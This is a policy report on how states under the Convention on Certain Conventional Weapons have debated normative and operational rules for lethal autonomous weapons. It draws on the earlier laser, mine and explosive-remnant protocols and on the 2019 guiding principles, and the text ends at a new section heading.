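# Normative and operational governance frameworks for lethal autonomous weapons

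## Autonomous weapons, the CCW and two kinds of rule

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The mandate for these talks has included the phrase "normative and operational framework" since 2019. Normative rules limit what armed forces may do with autonomous weapons, and may forbid some of them altogether. Operational rules govern how a state develops, reviews, tests, approves and fields them.

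### What makes a weapon autonomous

Warships have carried a weapon with this kind of autonomy since 1980. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy and several other navies use as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar searches the sky, software classifies what it detects, and the gun fires at any threat within seconds, without further orders. The crew decides when to turn this mode on but does not choose the individual targets.

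The gun is autonomous because the last human decision comes before a specific target is chosen. A rifleman chooses a target and then fires, whereas the crew of a Phalanx sets conditions, and the sensors and software determine which object meets them and when. This does not require artificial intelligence. Newer weapons use AI to recognise vehicles or people in camera images, which is much harder than spotting a fast object over open sea.

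In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recall that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic pointed to close-in guns and sentry systems in 2012 as forerunners of more autonomous weapons. The systems of the day, such as the Phalanx, had raised little legal or ethical concern, and the calls for a ban rested on predictions. The war in Ukraine has changed that. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties there daily, though he names no system, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an operator confirmed a given strike. These weapons appeal to militaries because they keep working when the radio link fails, and cheap ones are expendable. Blanchard worries most that the technology is unlikely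 to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a crowded battlefield.

The edges of the category are less clear. A drone whose pilot chooses targets over a video link falls outside it, even if software holds the altitude. France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) excluded such remotely piloted craft and "automated" systems, a group that on some readings would include the Phalanx. The CCW's expert group settled on a working characterization in September 2026, but Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it leaves key questions open.

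### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The main text of this framework treaty contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

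A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols and can choose which. In March 2025 UNODA's *High Contracting Parties* listed 128 states bound by the convention itself. Of these, 121 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and 99 had accepted the one on explosive remnants. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it.

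The parties normally meet once a year, and according to UNODA they review the operation of the whole convention every five years. These review conferences can also consider proposals for new protocols. The seventh opened on 16 November 2026. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on LAWS since 2017 and has lately met for ten days a year. Any CCW party can take part, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend. The group reports to the parties and cannot make law. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW repeats the task that the parties set the group in 2023, which is to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" is the CCW's neutral word for an agreed document that may or may not be legally binding.

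The parties decide matters of substance by consensus rather than by vote. The chair puts a proposal to the room, and it passes unless a state objects. This requires less than unanimous support, because a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. In autumn 2025 the parties chose a chair this way, through a written silence procedure.

The rule also gives every party power over procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting that meetings stay informal. The 2025 annual meeting nearly had no chair. Three regional groups said in September that they could not identify a candidate, and the Non-Aligned Movement then nominated Uganda's ambassador on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate.

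The effect on substance is larger. Midway through the November 2026 review conference, campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference nevertheless decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold works for a campaigning organisation, but *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service Jurist, also attributes the result to Russian and American opposition.

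Critics conclude that the CCW can produce only what its most reluctant party will accept. Defenders usually reply that rules on autonomous weapons matter little without the states that build them, and that the CCW keeps those states in the negotiations. In September 2026 Russia called it the best possible platform for the subject, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But this defence is incomplete, because a state that wants no part of a protocol can let it pass and then decline to join. Objecting instead lets the state avoid the pressure and expectations that a protocol creates even for states outside it. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority and adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but such resolutions are only recommendations.

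### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons whether or not the CCW parties agree on anything new. Three of its rules come up in nearly every argument about these weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

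People have to apply these rules. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in its 2020 session the GGE considered, as possible common ground, that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines". Proportionality in particular requires a person's judgement. A rifleman makes that judgement a moment before the shot, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon makes it at launch, and circumstances may change before the weapon strikes.

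### Two frameworks and one munition

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates the difference between normative and operational rules. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose one searches 20 square kilometres for armoured vehicles for up to two hours. An operator sets the search area and launches it. Software then compares the camera's images with the vehicle types in its training data, and the munition attacks the first match without anyone confirming the target.

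A normative framework is a set of rules that limit what armed forces may use such a weapon to do, including bans on some weapons. Its drafters have to decide whether the munition may attack only armoured vehicles or also lorries or people on foot. They also have to decide where it may attack, because an armoured vehicle on open steppe is probably military, while one in a town may be a bank's cash van. They have to set how long it may search, since a road that is empty at launch can carry a column of refugees ninety minutes later. Finally, they have to decide who controls the munition in flight: an operator who confirms each strike, an operator who can only call a strike off, or nobody after launch.

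An operational framework consists of the rules and procedures for developing, legally reviewing, testing, approving and fielding the weapon. Most of its questions arise long before the launch:

- Who reviewed the munition's legality, and did they know how the software picks a target?
- How did the engineers test it? Did they try it in snow, or against tractors and fire engines as well as tanks, and did they repeat the tests after each software update?
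- Who approved it for use, a procurement officer or a minister?
- Who received training, and do the operators know in what conditions the recognition fails?

Each kind of rule is weak without the other. Limiting a weapon to armoured vehicles means little if nobody has measured how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank. A munition can also pass every test and have every signature on file, yet still be launched over a crowded market district because nothing in the procedures prohibits its use there.

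States have not agreed on where to draw the line between the normative and operational frameworks. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) drew it between principles and the national measures that carry them out. Its normative half includes a commitment not to develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command, and its operational half includes training, testing and certification. These items fit the definitions above, but others do not, so a rule's heading does not reliably show which kind of rule it is. The *Outline* lists legal review as a principle although it is a procedure, and its operational half has commanders set the type of target and the limits in time and space, which are restrictions on use.

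### Binding and non-binding rules

Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from what it regulates. A state that breaks a binding rule violates international law and is responsible to other states for doing so. Breaking a non-binding rule may damage its reputation. The verb used in a rule does not settle whether the rule is binding. On 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it would join consensus on the GGE's elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations, even in the paragraphs that contain the word "must".

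Both kinds of framework can therefore take either legal form, and an example exists for each combination.

| | Binding between states | Not binding between states |
|---|---|---|
| **Normative** | The CCW protocol on blinding lasers | The provisions on control and human judgement in the GGE's elements of September 2026 |
| **Operational** | The duty to review new weapons in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons |

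The American directive binds officers and officials in the department, but the United States has no obligation to other countries to follow it and can change it without their agreement. Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, and neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party.

Diplomats often conflate the two distinctions. Blanchard and Goussac describe how Amandeep Singh Gill, an earlier chair of the GGE, sorted the proposals for a framework into legally binding instruments, documents short of a treaty, and clarifications of existing law. These categories concern legal form and don't specify what the rules would require of anyone with a loitering munition. Campaigners have done much the same. Human Rights Watch (2021) discussed the phrase "normative and operational framework" under the heading "Firm Support for New Law", and Stop Killer Robots' *Recommendations on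 the Normative and Operational Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems* included a legally binding instrument. This makes sense for campaigners because they want a treaty that limits use.

A government could instead want strict limits in a political declaration, or a treaty that requires only testing and legal review. Blanchard complains that such positions disappear in a "ban or bust" debate, where states seem to face a single choice for or against a treaty. The research behind this complaint rests partly on confidential interviews with state representatives, so outsiders cannot check which governments hold mixed views. But on the last night of the November 2026 conference, a draft did treat whether rules should be binding separately from what they should require. By Løvold's account, the text on the screen at around two in the morning no longer promised a binding protocol but still provided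 for "prohibitions and restrictions", and those words were also gone by half past three.

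## How earlier CCW protocols limited lasers, mines and explosive remnants

In December 2021 the CCW parties told the GGE to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" (United Nations, 2022), and they kept the clause when they renewed the mandate in 2023. Several states, including Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, wanted the group to read this clause in light of the convention's aim of developing international law (working paper in United Nations, 2022). But the existing protocols differ so much that supporters of almost any proposal can cite one of them. The protocol on lasers is a short text that imposes a ban, the one on mines combines limits on use with engineering standards, and the one on explosive remnants makes prevention voluntary.

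### The ban on lasers built to blind

Protocol IV, which the first review conference adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995, has four articles. It prohibits using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. States must also take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. Rangefinders and target designators remain legal, and the prohibition does not cover blindness they cause incidentally.

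Governments took nine years to agree on even this narrow limit. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban, gives the fullest account in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She recalls that Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter in 1986, when most governments took such weapons for science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, partly to answer the argument that a soldier is better off blinded than killed. In January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol. Its delegate said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

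Two products showed previously indifferent governments that blinding lasers existed and would spread. In a spring 1995 sales leaflet, the Chinese company Norinco promised that its portable laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to jam optical equipment but could also blind a person a kilometre away. A Human Rights Watch report on the American programmes prompted a Pentagon review, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, and three weeks before the conference the United States changed sides.

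The new American policy also supplied the ban's central wording. The ban required armies to give up little. Crootof (2015) points out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that states knew exactly which capability they were giving up and had substitutes for it, such as lasers that dazzle temporarily. States may still use a laser to kill a soldier but not one designed to blind him permanently, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre" but explainable.

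Lack of time also kept the text short. The Vienna negotiations dealt mainly with mines, and the chair set aside four half-days for lasers. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification, and there was no time to negotiate it. Austria's proposed article on consultations about compliance lapsed for the same reason. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges, so the protocol places the duty to take precautions on states.

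Delegations disagreed about the phrase "specifically designed". The French understood it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded delegates to spell out that the ban covers a laser even if blinding is only one of its functions. The delegates did not fully close another gap, concerning lasers used against optical equipment. A beam aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness is deliberate and therefore illegal, but a state could dispute this by citing the exemption for "laser systems used against optical equipment".

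So far as is known, states have kept to the ban. The US Army was ordered to end its rifle-mounted laser programme on 5 October, the day the negotiators settled the text, and Norinco apparently withdrew its laser from the market. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). As of 2015, Crootof knew of no violation and of no state that had used a blinding laser in war. This is a good record, but armies with adequate substitutes had little reason to break the ban.

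### Where mines may lie and how long they may last

The Vienna conference failed at its main task, amending the protocol on mines, and states needed two more sessions in Geneva before they adopted Amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. Mines resemble autonomous weapons more closely than lasers do, because no soldier chooses the individual victim. An army decides where to lay a mine, but whoever comes near sets it off.

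The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) applies distinction and proportionality to mines and limits where, for how long and under what supervision armies may use them. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines that lack the required self-destruction and self-deactivation features must lie inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. The army must clear them before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over that responsibility. Mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees need no fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps civilians out.

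A technical annex adds standards for the mines themselves, which are binding because the protocol requires weapons to "strictly comply" with the annex. Anti-personnel mines must give common mine detectors a signal equivalent to that of at least 8 grams of iron in a single piece. Anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, or laid by hand outside marked areas, must also self-destruct, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. Each of these mines also needs a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

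Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them activate. On day 30, up to 100 may have failed to self-destruct. On day 120, at most one may still work. If none of the 100 self-destructs late, the back-up has to disable 99 of them, so it may fail in at most 1% of the mines that reach it:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one mine in 1,000.

The 1% applies only to mines that have already failed to self-destruct, which a manufacturer who tests the two mechanisms separately can miss. If the back-up fails in 1% of a whole batch of 1,000 mines, ten mines have a faulty back-up. If the two failures are unrelated, about one of those ten will also have failed to self-destruct, and the batch meets the standard on average. If a single manufacturing fault disables both mechanisms, all ten can still be live on day 120, which is ten times the limit.

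These limits cover only how long the mines remain dangerous. All 1,000 mines may be live on day 20, and none can distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

The protocol also left states room to avoid or delay some restrictions. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". The protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches, and Austria declared its understanding that an anti-tampering device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine. States could also defer the detectability and self-destruction standards for older mines for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. During the deferral,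 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement.

By July 2025, the protocol had 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. They must train their forces and punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules. But they report on their own compliance, and the protocol gives no outsider the right to test their mines, so the failure rates are hard to check. Many governments found this approach too weak, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty outside the CCW that bans anti-personnel mines outright.

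### Voluntary measures against duds

Shells and bombs that fail to explode endanger civilians much as mines do. The CCW parties adopted Protocol V, the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, on 28 November 2003. It requires whoever controls the territory after the fighting to mark and clear the remnants as soon as feasible. A state that fired the munitions but does not control the territory must help where feasible and, subject to its security interests, share what it recorded about them.

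The protocol only "encouraged" states to prevent duds. An annex describes good practice in manufacture, storage and training. It recommends that factories run certified quality controls and test-fire sample munitions under a range of conditions before the army accepts a batch. It also recommends that armies record when each batch was made and how they stored it, and periodically test-fire samples from old stocks. The annex is almost purely an operational framework, and states have no legal duty to follow it.

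In 2010 the parties adopted a guide to the manufacturing and storage measures and recommended it as best practice, according to the United Nations (2011), and in April 2011 their experts discussed the management of munitions. Such meetings can spread good methods, but the protocol does not require any state to publish a dud rate, so it is difficult to know whether munitions became more reliable as a result. Løvold reports that in November 2026 negotiators briefly considered a mixture of binding and voluntary parts, similar to the protocol's, for autonomous weapons.

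### The cluster munitions protocol that failed

Cluster munitions scatter small submunitions over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can injure people decades later. The CCW talks on them were going slowly when Norway started negotiations outside the CCW. According to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, the United States had resisted a CCW negotiation and asked for one only in 2007, in reaction to the Norwegian process. This process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, which bans the weapons completely. The CCW talks continued in parallel on a draft for states that would not accept the ban.

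The draft considered at the November 2011 review conference would have required states to destroy all cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had either a failure rate of 1% or less or a single safeguard mechanism, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*. On that description, a munition with a safeguard would have been acceptable whatever its measured failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, an attack with 10,000 submunitions would still leave about 100 duds.

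On the last day, more than 50 states declared that the draft did not command consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* reports that they objected because it did not prohibit use and would bring too little humanitarian benefit. By its count, 76 CCW parties had already joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) describes the draft as an attempt to weaken that ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had backed the draft, and India's ambassador regretted the loss of a sixth protocol. Current proposals for a sixth protocol concern autonomous weapons.

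In this case, the states that wanted stricter rules used the consensus rule to block weaker ones. Blocking the draft meant that some of the largest holders of cluster munitions, which remained outside the ban, were not obliged to destroy old stocks. Ireland had seen value in binding those states if the new protocol was compatible with the 2008 convention, according to a statement in the records of its parliament (Oireachtas, 2012). But the draft would also have approved weapons that the 2008 convention had already prohibited. The conference agreed no mandate for further work, and the compromise has not been revived.

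### From timers and lasers to software

Campaigners have mostly wanted to copy the laser ban. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written with a Harvard law clinic, urged CCW delegates to adopt a similar ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Its best argument is that such a ban need not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones, since the laser ban did not restrict rangefinders, as governments had feared in 1995 that it would.

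Crootof's article, a reply to that paper, lists twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. She finds that only one, the engagement of civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use autonomous weapons, nothing else reacts as fast, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a weapon acted on its own. Human Rights Watch accepts that these weapons would change warfare far more than lasers would, and concludes that a ban is all the more urgent. That may be a good reason to want a ban, but Crootof asks whether armies would accept one. The wider use of such weapons since 2015 has strengthened her argument.

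A ban based on design also works poorly for software. Norinco printed its laser's purpose in the leaflet, but a software change can allow a loitering munition to attack without the operator confirmation it previously required, with no change to the airframe.

The mine protocol's limits on use carry over more easily, because they do not depend on what is inside the weapon. A rule could confine a loitering munition to an area that soldiers watch and keep clear of civilians, for a fixed number of hours. An army could document its compliance with a map and a launch log. However, the rule would make these munitions much less useful, since they are most useful behind enemy lines, where soldiers cannot fence off an area. Using a timer or a battery to end the danger also carries over, and the GGE's elements of September 2026 again cover self-destruction.

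Failure rates are harder to transfer from mines to autonomous weapons. A mine's timer works in much the same way whoever is nearby, but target-recognition errors depend on what is in the camera's view. Suppose software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. If it scans ten civilian vehicles on open steppe, the chance of a false match is about 1%. If it scans 2,000 in a town, it will make two false matches on average.

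A low failure rate is harder to verify for recognition software than for mines. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A mine factory could run that many. Recognition software would need a comparable set of trials for each kind of terrain and weather, and new ones after any update that affects recognition. A numerical standard for autonomous weapons would therefore have to specify the conditions in which it applies. Protocol V's advice to test over a range of conditions and keep a record of every batch suits software well if each version is treated as a new batch.

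Technical rules also become outdated. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the case for the laser ban assumed the blindness would be incurable, but medicine may one day be able to treat it. Any figures set for recognition software would probably need revising much sooner. The parties to the mine protocol hold a conference every year, and the parties to a protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same to revise its figures. But if those meetings also worked by consensus, a single objection could keep an outdated figure in place.

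## The guiding principles of 2019 and the phrase in the mandate

The diplomats who wrote the earlier protocols at least knew that they were writing protocols. The governments in the GGE had not agreed on that. In the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), they recorded four options:

- a legally binding instrument that would prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, or ensure human control over their "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets
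- a political declaration of principles such as human control and accountability, with some provision for transparency and technology review
- further work on existing law and practice, including the exchange of good practices and better legal reviews
- no further legal measures, because IHL already applies in full

These four options differ mainly in legal form, so choosing one would not have settled what an army may do with a loitering munition. The group noted that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

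Most states wanted a treaty, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018), and many wanted a declaration. The August 2018 session ran eight hours over time, and ICT4Peace (2018) reports that the group rejected both proposals and kept its existing mandate. The delegates did agree on ten "possible guiding principles". They added one more in 2019, and that November the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW endorsed all eleven.

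### What the eleven principles cover

Four of the principles bear on how armed forces use autonomous weapons, three concern only development and review, and four do neither.

| | Content | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | Use |
| (b) | Humans keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, across the weapon's whole life cycle | Use and development |
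| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with international law | Use and development |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | Use and development |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Review |
| (f) | States developing or buying weapons should consider security, hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation | Development |
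| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment | Development |
| (h) | States should consider how the technology could help uphold the law | Neither |
| (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human | Neither |
| (j) | Discussions and policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology | Neither |
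| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue | Neither |

The principles on use add very little to existing law. None specifies a type of target, an area or a time limit, and none bans a weapon. An objection to launching the loitering munition over a crowded town would have to come from IHL, which applied before principle (a) existed. The clearest prohibition the GGE agreed in 2019 also comes from existing IHL, and it appears in the conclusions of the group's report, not among the principles. As Digital Watch records it, armed forces must not use a weapon based on these technologies if it is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use.

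Principles (e), (f) and (g) are closer to instructions, because an inspector could check whether someone reviewed the munition's legality or assessed the risk of hacking. But they contain no standard comparable to the failure rates in the mine protocol, and no rule about who must approve the result.

Principle (c), added in 2019, refers to "human-machine interaction", which can mean almost any arrangement between a weapon and its crew. Austria, Brazil, Chile, South Africa and others wanted the GGE's text to refer to human control, which would have been stronger. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (Acheson, 2019) reports that the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to that term. France did so even though its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that no machine deciding over life and death should "escape any form of human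 control".

Legal reviews also had opponents that week, but the chair kept the reviews in the report, citing their wide support. Human control had wide support too. Acheson, who monitors the talks for Reaching Critical Will, attributes the different treatment to a bias towards Western states, the main promoters of reviews. The content of the two rules probably mattered as well, since a state that already reviews its weapons gives up nothing by endorsing reviews, whereas a requirement of human control could rule out weapons it wants to build.

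### How "operational" joined "normative"

The phrase took shape over a few days in August 2019. The GGE's chair that year, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, was drafting a mandate for the next two years, and the early draft referred only to a "normative framework". On 15 August Human Rights Watch (2019) asked whether this meant a binding instrument "or another type of product". Four days later ICRAC (2019), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, complained of the framework's "unknown or unstated legal status". The chair circulated a new version that night, and the next day delegates were commenting on "normative and operational frameworks".

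Adding "operational" did not make the phrase much clearer. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the meeting that it was "still unclear what such frameworks actually are". Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, considered the vagueness deliberate. The 28 states then calling for a ban could read the phrase as the promise of a treaty, and others could read it as political guidelines or something weaker. The American delegation objected to the phrase because it was convinced that the phrase meant a treaty. Acheson does not name anyone who had asked for "operational" to be added.

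The last dispute was over the word "development". When the session ended at 03:08 on a Thursday morning, delegates had agreed that the group would work on the clarification and consideration of "aspects of the normative and operational framework", but had not agreed to include its development. A government can clarify or consider existing rules without adding any, whereas developing them suggests something new. The delegates left the decision to the annual meeting in November.

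According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), an account by two campaigners, most states that addressed the matter at that meeting supported "development". Russia and the United States still opposed both a binding instrument and political measures, arguing that existing law was enough. Diplomats negotiated the final report behind closed doors, as Acheson (2019) complains in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* The mandate included the word, calling for the GGE to make recommendations, adopted by consensus, on "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" for technologies related to LAWS.

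Those who wanted development got a weakened form of it. The August draft had referred to developing "frameworks", in the plural and without an article, which suggests that states would have to create them. The final text refers to "the" framework, as if one already existed, and only to "aspects" of it. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", so it did not have to recommend a course of action. Brehm, writing for the campaign group Article 36, quoted the wording in a heading and added "what?!"

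### How states and campaigners read the two adjectives

The CCW parties never defined "normative" or "operational". The 2019 decision and the 2023 mandate both use the words without explanation.

Gjorgjinski came closest to a definition. Five days before the November 2019 meeting, he suggested in an addendum to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that work on the normative framework might set limits on the types and degrees of autonomy that are acceptable in the critical functions. Work on the operational framework might then collect best practices for designing, deploying and using weapons within those limits. But this was a summary "from the Chair's point of view", and the parties did not adopt it.

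Article 36's *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* divides the subject much as Gjorgjinski did. It calls for legal rules that constrain certain developments and behaviours, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for further rules on design and operation. Gjorgjinski expected the operational half to consist of good practices, while Article 36 wanted rules there too.

In 2020 a new chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments for recommendations on the framework. He invited them to write about the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists commentaries from 24 individual states, a joint one from nine states, and one from the Non-Aligned Movement. In the chair's request, "operational" referred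 to how a government carries out principles it has already accepted. The request also reversed Gjorgjinski's order, because states were now describing their practices before agreeing on any boundaries.

*Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (Government of Canada, 2022) puts principle (a), on the application of IHL, into operation through national legal reviews and compliance with the law throughout a weapon's life. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (United States, 2020) proposes conclusions or good practices for principles (a) to (e) but does not classify any of them as normative or operational. Under principle (c), for example, it recommends that trained operators be able to readily understand the weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Many of these practices were already US policy.

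The American commentary covers substance as well as procedure. Under principle (a), it proposes that a commander may lawfully use a weapon to attack targets he did not know about when he activated it, if the area itself is a military objective or the weapon is reliable enough at identifying military targets. On this view, the loitering munition could be used to search for targets over a tank depot. On a road with mixed traffic, its use would depend on how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, how many civilians are likely to be there during the search, and what precautions the crew has taken. These conditions on use belong in a normative framework, but the United States presented them as clarifications of existing law.

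This fitted the American position on form. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States argued that the parties should settle substance before form, that nobody had shown the need for a treaty, and that new technology could make written conclusions obsolete. It called the guiding principles the best means of developing "the normative framework that is immediately available to parties". A year earlier, the American delegation had objected to the phrase in the mandate as code for a treaty, but it was now using half of that phrase to argue against one. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States added that a common understanding of existing law might resolve the dispute over whether new law was needed.

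Campaigners resisted this use of the principles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had some reason to worry, wrote that they were never "an end in themselves". In September 2019, before the CCW parties had endorsed the principles, foreign ministers from dozens of countries had backed them at the United Nations, in an initiative led by France and Germany. Article 36 (2019) objected that the list was meant to guide discussions, but the two governments were presenting it as a political declaration, which was one of the outcomes the GGE was supposed to be deciding on.

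The ambiguity let the talks continue. Under the mandate, a government that wanted a treaty could call its draft "development", and one that wanted no new rules could submit a list of its own procedures. But a chair could not use the wording to show that either had failed to do what the parties had asked. The disagreement of 2018 remained unresolved when the group had to write its recommendations.

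### The Sixth Review Conference

By April 2021 the delegates had at least discussed stronger language than principle (c), which had asked only that states consider "a range of factors". According to Digital Watch, the chair's summary of the 2020 session listed, as a possible basis for consensus, a duty on states to ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. States would do this partly by constraining the weapon and the parameters of its use, which for the munition could mean a smaller search area or a shorter flight.

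The group met three more times in 2021, the last time from 2 to 8 December. The options under discussion had barely changed in three years: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more clarity about existing law, or no further legal measures. Delegates could not agree on recommendations, or even on how to record their discussions, so the chair's text went into an annex as a summary under the chair's responsibility.

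The review conference opened five days later and did no better. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any progress towards legally binding rules. Japan's involvement was surprising because it was not among the eight states that Wareham and Kantack had listed as opponents of new law two years earlier, although Russia and the United States were. Opposition therefore extended beyond the two governments that campaigners usually blamed, or had come to do so.

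The GGE received a mandate to continue in 2022, and the phrase "normative and operational framework" remained in use, though in a lesser role. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023) was still considering "other options related to the normative and operational framework". When the parties renewed the mandate in November 2023, they asked for elements of an instrument and mentioned the framework only among the things to take into account, as the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW later recalled. The mandate no longer included the word "development", which had taken until November 2019 to settle.

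The guiding principles have lasted, but their value is disputed. The obvious criticism is that they are not legally binding. The GGE affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and a state does not breach an international obligation merely by ignoring principle (g), on risk assessment. Principles (a) and (e) refer to binding duties, but those duties come from other law. The campaign group Article 36 questioned whether the list would influence the push towards more autonomous weapons.

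Supporters can reply that later texts build on the principles. The American delegation called them the foundation of the GGE's work, and the parties have repeatedly told the group to build on its earlier conclusions. Some later wording clearly derives from the principles. Principle (b), under which accountability cannot pass to machines, reappears in the 2020 summary as the statement that IHL imposes obligations on people and states, "not machines". The passage on human judgement addresses the same subject as principle (c) and places greater demands on states.

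This reply is good evidence that the principles influenced vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they influenced limits. The restrictions on targets, duration and area in the GGE's 2023 report have no counterpart among the eleven principles. Building on a principle also did not always make it stricter. Principle (j) protects "peaceful uses" of autonomous technology from interference. The corresponding passage in the 2020 summary would have protected the use of the weapons technology itself, as well as "civilian and military research and development" of it.

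## Proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest

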